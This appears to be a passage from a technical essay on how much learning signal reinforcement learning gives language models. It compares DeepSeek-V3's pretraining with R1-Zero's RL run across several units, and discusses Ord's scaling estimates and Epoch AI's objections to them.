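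The parts of the gradient that differ between blocks are harder to learn from. Yao and colleagues subtracted the shared part and compared the remainder between two separate halves of the rollouts for the single mathematics problem. The cosine similarity between the halves was 0.79 for the first 128 tokens but only 0.07 beyond 1,024 tokens, where the rollouts had diverged. At around the same depth, one rollout was still reorganizing its argument while another was checking its final answer. A correction specific to one of these stages may still be useful, but averaging out the noise in it takes many rollouts.

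These results led Yao and colleagues to a method that shortens rollouts by drawing a random maximum length for each batch, a multiple of 1,024 tokens up to 7,168. In the setting that worked best for mathematics, half of the batches stop at 1,024 tokens and one in seven may run to the full length. Training on the full set of problems reached 63.2% accuracy, a negligible difference from the 62.5% reached by ordinary on-policy distillation, and each update took 45% as many tokens and 45% as much time. For programming, a setting with longer rollouts kept accuracy competitive with about 60% of the tokens and time.

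The same experiment also shows the limits of the plateau at 1,024 tokens. When 97% of batches stopped there, accuracy on mathematics reached only 58.2%, more than 4 points below full-length training, which used the same number of updates but far more tokens. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that rollouts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens clearly beat 1,024 in self-distillation. Later tokens contribute more across a varied set of problems than a frozen set of answers to one problem suggests.

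It is also uncertain how much of the shared direction is knowledge that only the teacher has. Yao and colleagues cite work by Ding and Zhang in which much of the gain from on-policy distillation survived when the teacher's scores were noisy, and training without a teacher reproduced part of the gain. A simple shared change, such as greater confidence or a better-organized style of reasoning, would fit both findings, and a model could learn such a change equally well from many different tokens.

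### Training only on uncertain tokens

Another way to reduce the number of tokens that carry a signal is to select them by how uncertain the model was. Grammar or the current step of algebra nearly determines most tokens in a rollout. Kaur and colleagues call a position a fork if the most likely token has a probability below 0.25. In thinking rollouts from Qwen3-4B, about 8% of positions were forks, and at about 69% of positions the most likely token had a probability above 0.65.

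Policy gradients already give more weight to uncertain tokens. An even choice between two options produces an average squared gradient about 25 times as large as a choice at 99% to 1%. If a tenth of the tokens in a rollout are even choices and the rest are nearly certain, that tenth accounts for about three quarters of the total squared gradient. Dropping the predictable tokens would therefore change the update little.

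In the 2025 paper Beyond the 80/20 Rule, Wang, Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models only on the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. This matched ordinary training on an 8-billion-parameter model and did better on larger ones, whereas training on the other four fifths did much worse. Selecting the tokens doesn't use rewards, so the selected fifth contains no more outside information than the full rollout. The selection changes how much of the update goes to tokens where the model had several plausible options.

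Yao and colleagues apply the same idea to distillation. Their method, TIP, selects tokens by the student's entropy and by how far the student and teacher disagree, and they report that a small subset can keep much of the benefit of scoring every token. Measuring disagreement helps find confident mistakes. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.10, the student's entropy is close to zero, but the advantage is −2.3 and the token is well worth correcting.

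Selecting tokens in this way saves little compute, because the model still has to generate the other 80% to reach the selected ones. A run that generates a billion tokens and updates on 200 million of them could fairly be reported as using either number. Shorter rollouts, as in the random-length method, also reduce the number of tokens generated.

### Reinforcement learning on pretraining text

All of the methods so far use problems with checkable answers or a teacher, but a last group uses reinforcement learning to predict ordinary text. In Reinforcement Pre-Training, which researchers at Microsoft proposed in 2025, the model reasons in writing before it predicts the next token of a document, and it gets a reward if the prediction is right. RLP, which researchers at NVIDIA proposed the same year, rewards the model according to how much its reasoning helped. The reward is the log-probability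 the model gives the actual next token after reasoning, minus the log-probability that a slowly updated copy of the model gives it without reasoning.

Suppose the next word in a physics text is "decreases", and a short derivation raises the model's probability for it from 0.25 to 0.50. The reward is ln(0.50/0.25), or 0.69. A derivation that favored "increases" and lowered the probability of "decreases" to 0.05 would get −1.61. As in GRPO, training applies the same advantage to every token of the derivation, so the usual credit assignment problem remains: tokens that helped are not distinguished from those that didn't. But the reward can be computed at any position in any document, without a checker or an answer key. Because it varies continuously, a group of attempts that all fail to predict the word can still provide a signal.

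The outside information in such a reward comes from a single token of text, which ordinary pretraining would have used directly. If the model writes 16 derivations of 500 tokens each, it generates 8,000 tokens to learn from that one. Doing this for every tenth token of a million-token collection would produce 800 million rollout tokens.

Nearly all of those tokens count as reinforcement learning by training method. But the run's source of information was at most a million tokens of human-written text, and the model was rewarded for predicting that text. The derivations can take any form that helps the prediction, so the text constrains what the model predicts but not how it reasons. A reinforcement learning share computed from token counts would be nearly the same for this run as for one that rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems, although the two runs push the model towards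 quite different things.

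## Published training runs counted in different units

DeepSeek has published enough about one model's pretraining and a later reinforcement learning run on it to compare the two runs in several units, which is unusual. The pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the same model after reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. The ratio between the two runs varies greatly with the unit.

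### Counting the two runs

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens in sequences of up to about 4,000 tokens. The batch grew from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences over the first 469 billion tokens and then stayed at that size. If every sequence had 4,096 tokens, a full batch had 62.9 million tokens, and the remaining 14.3 trillion tokens took about 228,000 updates. If the batch grew steadily, the first 469 billion tokens took about 15,000 updates, for a total of 243,000.

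R1-Zero's training had 10,400 updates, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, which gives 5,324,800 rollouts. Their length is harder to establish, because *DeepSeek-R1* gives it only as a chart. The average rises roughly in a straight line from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,200 updates. At that point DeepSeek doubled the length limit, and the average jumped. Suppose it was 15,000 tokens for the last 2,200 updates. Then the total is

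8,200 × 512 × 4,750 + 2,200 × 512 × 15,000 ≈ 37 billion tokens

or about 6,900 per rollout. Replacing the assumed 15,000 with 9,000 or 20,000 gives a total of 30 or 42 billion. The length limits also set a firm ceiling. If every rollout had run to its limit, the total would have been 211 billion tokens, still only 1.4% of the pretraining figure.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports running 512 H800 processors for about 198 hours, or 101,000 processor hours. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, puts DeepSeek-V3 at 2.788 million H800 processor hours, including some training after pretraining.

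The last column of the table shows what k, in rollout tokens per text token, would be if each unit accurately measured signal.

| Unit | Pretraining | R1-Zero | Ratio | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 243,000 | 10,400 | 23 to 1 | 0.06 |
| Processor hours | 2.8 million | 101,000 | 28 to 1 | 0.07 |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 400 to 1 | 1 |
| Sequences or rollouts | 3.6 billion | 5.3 million | 680 to 1 | 1.7 |
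| Separately scored outcomes | 14.8 trillion | 5.3 million | 2.8 million to 1 | 6,900 |
| Bits, at 3 per text token and 1 per rollout | 44 trillion | 5.3 million | 8.3 million to 1 | 21,000 |

The top and bottom ratios differ by a factor of about 360,000. Reinforcement learning makes up 4% of the training when measured in updates, but about 0.00001% when measured in bits. The uncertainty about rollout length has a much smaller effect, moving the token ratio only between about 350 and 490 to 1.

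### How firm each row is

The number of updates mostly reflects the developer's choice of batch size. In the GRPO batch-size experiments, the same model reached the same accuracy in anywhere from 6 to 200 updates. For R1-Zero, it isn't obvious what to count as an update. The model generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, and DeepSeek split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch. This means the model generated new rollouts only 650 times, and counting those rounds instead changes the ratio from 23 to 1 to about 370 to 1.

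Per token, R1-Zero's training took about 15 times as many processor hours as DeepSeek-V3's. By the usual rule of thumb, the extra operations for a rollout token explain only a factor of two. Much of the rest probably comes from generating text one token at a time, and some from waiting for long rollouts and checking answers. A faster system for generating text would reduce reinforcement learning's share of the hours without changing what the model learned.

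The count of scored outcomes also depends on what counts as an outcome. DeepSeek-V3 learned to predict the next two tokens at each position, so it had nearly 30 trillion losses. The losses for the second token had less weight, and they added no outside information because they used the same text. R1-Zero got two scores per rollout, one for accuracy and one for format, and DeepSeek added them with equal weight. If each score is 0 or 1, the sum has three possible values and carries at most 1.6 bits. But the format rule is the same for every question, so once the model follows it reliably, the format score adds almost no information.

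One bit per rollout, which Thinking Machines also assumes for R1-Zero, is too high for questions with a single correct answer, where a group of 16 rollouts provides at most 4.1 bits. If all the questions were of this kind, the 332,800 groups would provide at most 1.4 million bits, and the ratio would be 33 million to 1. This limit doesn't apply to programming problems, which have many correct answers. The multiple-choice science questions in DeepSeek's data have only four to eight options, so each provides at most 3 bits, however many rollouts the model writes.

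The number of distinct questions would help refine the count, but DeepSeek's figures for it are hard to reconcile. The paper describes the run as 1.6 passes over the data, which implies 208,000 questions, but its table of reinforcement learning data lists about 80,000 reasoning questions.

The pretraining figure is also an estimate. If we use Thinking Machines' figure of one bit per token instead of Ord's three, pretraining supplied 15 trillion bits and the ratio falls to 2.8 million to 1. Not all of those bits came from people, because DeepSeek used ordinary web pages and e-books and noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

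### Longer rollouts, the same number of rewards

If R1-Zero's rollouts had been twice as long, the run would have used 74 billion tokens and the token ratio would have fallen from 400 to 1 to 200 to 1, but the number of rewards would still have been 5.3 million. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* puts today's rollouts at up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens per rollout, the run would have used about a trillion tokens for the same 5.3 million rewards, and reinforcement learning would have made up 7% of all training tokens instead of 0.25%.

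Something similar happened within the run. By the estimate above, the first 2,000 updates supplied 19% of the rewards using 4% of the tokens, while the last 2,200 supplied 21% of the rewards using 46% of the tokens. At one bit per rollout, the ceiling fell from 0.002 bits per token at the start to less than 0.0001 at the end. A k based on bits would therefore have risen about 30-fold during the run, even though the model, method and kind of question stayed the same.

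DeepSeek reduced its batch size for longer sequences in pretraining but not in reinforcement learning. After the main pretraining run, the company trained DeepSeek-V3 to handle longer text in two short stages, with sequences of about 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens. It cut the batch from 15,360 sequences to 1,920 and then 480, which kept every update at 62.9 million tokens. In R1-Zero's training, it kept 512 rollouts per update and let the number of tokens per update grow from about 260,000 to several million. These choices make sense if the natural unit of data is the token in pretraining and the rollout in reinforcement learning, though memory and speed could also explain them.

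### Training that fits neither column

R1-Zero's training is easy to classify, but DeepSeek-R1, the model the company built for users, went through two stages of reinforcement learning, each preceded by supervised fine-tuning. The second round of fine-tuning used 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. DeepSeek made two to three passes over them, so this stage processed 9 to 13 billion tokens. With 128 examples per batch, it took 12,600 to 18,900 updates, more than in all of R1-Zero's training.

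All of this training uses next-token prediction, but about 94% of the tokens are in reasoning examples whose solutions came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same examples, without applying reinforcement learning to them.

Comparisons in processor hours also depend on which stages are counted. DeepSeek lists 41,000 hours for R1, or 1 for every 68 spent on DeepSeek-V3. However, R1's first fine-tuning examples were R1-Zero solutions that people and another model had rewritten to be more readable. Including R1-Zero's training and the creation of the fine-tuning data brings the total to 147,000 hours, or 1 for every 19 spent on DeepSeek-V3.

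### What developers of closed models withhold

Filling in the table for a closed model would require its pretraining token count, its batch size, and the number, length and scoring of its rollouts, which developers rarely publish. Ord notes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that companies often treat the training curves of their leading models as confidential, and that OpenAI removed the absolute compute figures from its best-known charts. xAI gave one of the few public indications in its July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, which included a chart suggesting that the company had spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not quite reached that point.

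Going roughly by DeepSeek's figures, scaling up R1-Zero's run to use as many processor hours as DeepSeek-V3's training would produce about 146 million rollouts and a trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning would then account for half of the combined hours, 6% of the tokens and about 0.0003% of the bits. Steven Byrnes guessed 0.01% of the information for the same case, about 30 times as much. Both estimates depend on many assumptions, and longer rollouts would lower the share of bits further because each reward would take more processor time.

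### A small share with a large effect

The smallest of these ratios would be a misleading measure of what R1-Zero's training achieved. The run made the model about five times as likely to solve an AIME 2024 problem. For the same processor hours, DeepSeek could have extended pretraining by about 3.6%, or 540 billion tokens. Those tokens would have supplied about 1.6 trillion bits, 300,000 times the most that the reinforcement learning run could have supplied. Nobody ran this comparison, but 3.6% more web text would very probably not have improved the model's performance in competition mathematics by a similar amount.

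The effect was also uneven. *DeepSeek-R1* compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, the version of the same base model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for ordinary use:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.3% |
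| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% |

This is roughly what the bit count suggests, with little change in factual knowledge and a large change in reasoning ability. The five-point gain on SimpleQA doesn't require new facts, because reasoning before answering may help the model recall more of what it learned in pretraining. R1-Zero's low score on IF-Eval is mainly due to its lack of fine-tuning.

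Over R1-Zero's training run, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one piece of reasoning. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-weight model mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning continued, unless the reward included a term for language consistency. So a run that accounts for a ten-millionth of the bits can make a model's reasoning visibly less like human writing.

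### Ord's scaling estimate

If rollout tokens carry so little signal, we might expect performance to improve slowly as developers add more reinforcement learning. Ord looked for this in the two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale. One shows the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows the compute the trained model uses to answer, called inference.

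On the inference graph, 100 times as much compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. On the reinforcement learning graph, the same increase raises it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so the same gain requires twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute requires 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

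Ord's estimate of 10,000 is a round number. A rise from 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute. Ord checks his estimate against a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 7,400 times as much compute.

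His second check compares o3 with o1. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning, and o3 reaches the same accuracy with about a third of the tokens, as the estimate predicts. GPT-5 likewise needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. This fits the estimate if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but that figure is inferred from the expected pattern, so the GPT-5 result doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

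Ord extends the estimate to pretraining using two earlier studies, one of them on board games. They found that matching the effect of 100 times as much training takes roughly 1,000 times as much inference. Combining the two rates, he estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a million-fold to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, which is about the increase from one GPT generation to the next. He adds that this fits with reinforcement learning getting less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

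Reinforcement learning could still be good value while it was a small part of the total cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

### A constant inefficiency doesn't change the slope

A reader of Ord's essay found a gap in the link between scaling and information. Suppose accuracy follows

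accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

If reinforcement learning extracts only a ten-thousandth as much from each unit of compute, we replace compute with compute/10,000, which gives

accuracy = a − 4b + b × log₁₀(compute)

The curve moves to the right by four tenfold steps, but its slope is still b, so every further tenfold increase brings the same gain as before. A constant k, however large, therefore can't explain reinforcement learning's shallower slope, which requires the signal per unit of compute to fall as training continues. Ord agreed that the information argument was not quite the right shape to explain what he had observed.

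Growing rollouts would make the signal fall in this way. If rollout length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total tokens rise with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times as many tokens yield only 10 times as many rewards. If accuracy depends on the logarithm of the number of rewards, this halves its slope against log compute. R1-Zero's rollouts started at about 500 tokens instead of zero, so the effect was slightly weaker. By the straight-line estimate, going from 800 to 8,000 updates multiplied the rewards by 10 and the tokens by about 51.

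Length could therefore account for most of a twofold difference in slope. Ord's comparison with pretraining implies a threefold difference, because it compares six tenfold increases with two. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the older studies of training and inference.

Falling information per reward could also contribute. On MATH, R1-Zero's accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90% to 95%, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run. As pass rates rose, more groups would have contained only correct answers and so given no signal. Overfitting is another possible cause, if the model learned more from later rewards about its training problems and less about the benchmark.

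Developers can address all of these causes, for example by adding harder or more varied problems or limiting the length of rollouts. The reader who raised the objection guessed that reinforcement learning would eventually need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases as pretraining, instead of 3. A changing k also matters in practice, because if k grows with rollout length, each further gain takes more compute than the last, whereas a fixed k would multiply the compute needed only once.

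### How much the data can support

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI progress, accepts much of Ord's argument but doubts the figure of 10,000. It objects that Ord reads slopes off a few points on graphs without numbers on the compute axis. The missing numbers matter less than this suggests, because OpenAI later published a version of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked, confirming that both cover a factor of about 100. But the points are still few, and they come from one company's models on one kind of mathematics test.

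Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. It cites a study in which a method called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. That study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so its result may not hold at their scale. If it did, doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would make reinforcement learning scale as well as inference, and the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost, and that methods and training problems have probably improved considerably since.

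The exchange rate also applies only over a limited range. Reinforcement learning can enable a model to do some tasks that it couldn't do before, however long it worked on them, and no amount of inference is equivalent to that. Ord and Epoch AI agree that such gains come largely from learning to make good use of longer answers. In one comparison that Ord cites, a reasoning model could productively use about 30 times as many tokens as the model it was probably built from, and most of its improvement came from the extra length.

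But answers can also get shorter. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million that December. If developers can also shorten rollouts during training, each reward will require fewer tokens, and the slope could improve even if the number of bits per reward stays the same.

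None of these graphs can be used to measure k itself. A constant difference in signal per token would appear as a horizontal distance between the pretraining and reinforcement learning curves, but finding that distance requires the absolute amount of compute behind each point, and OpenAI published only relative amounts.
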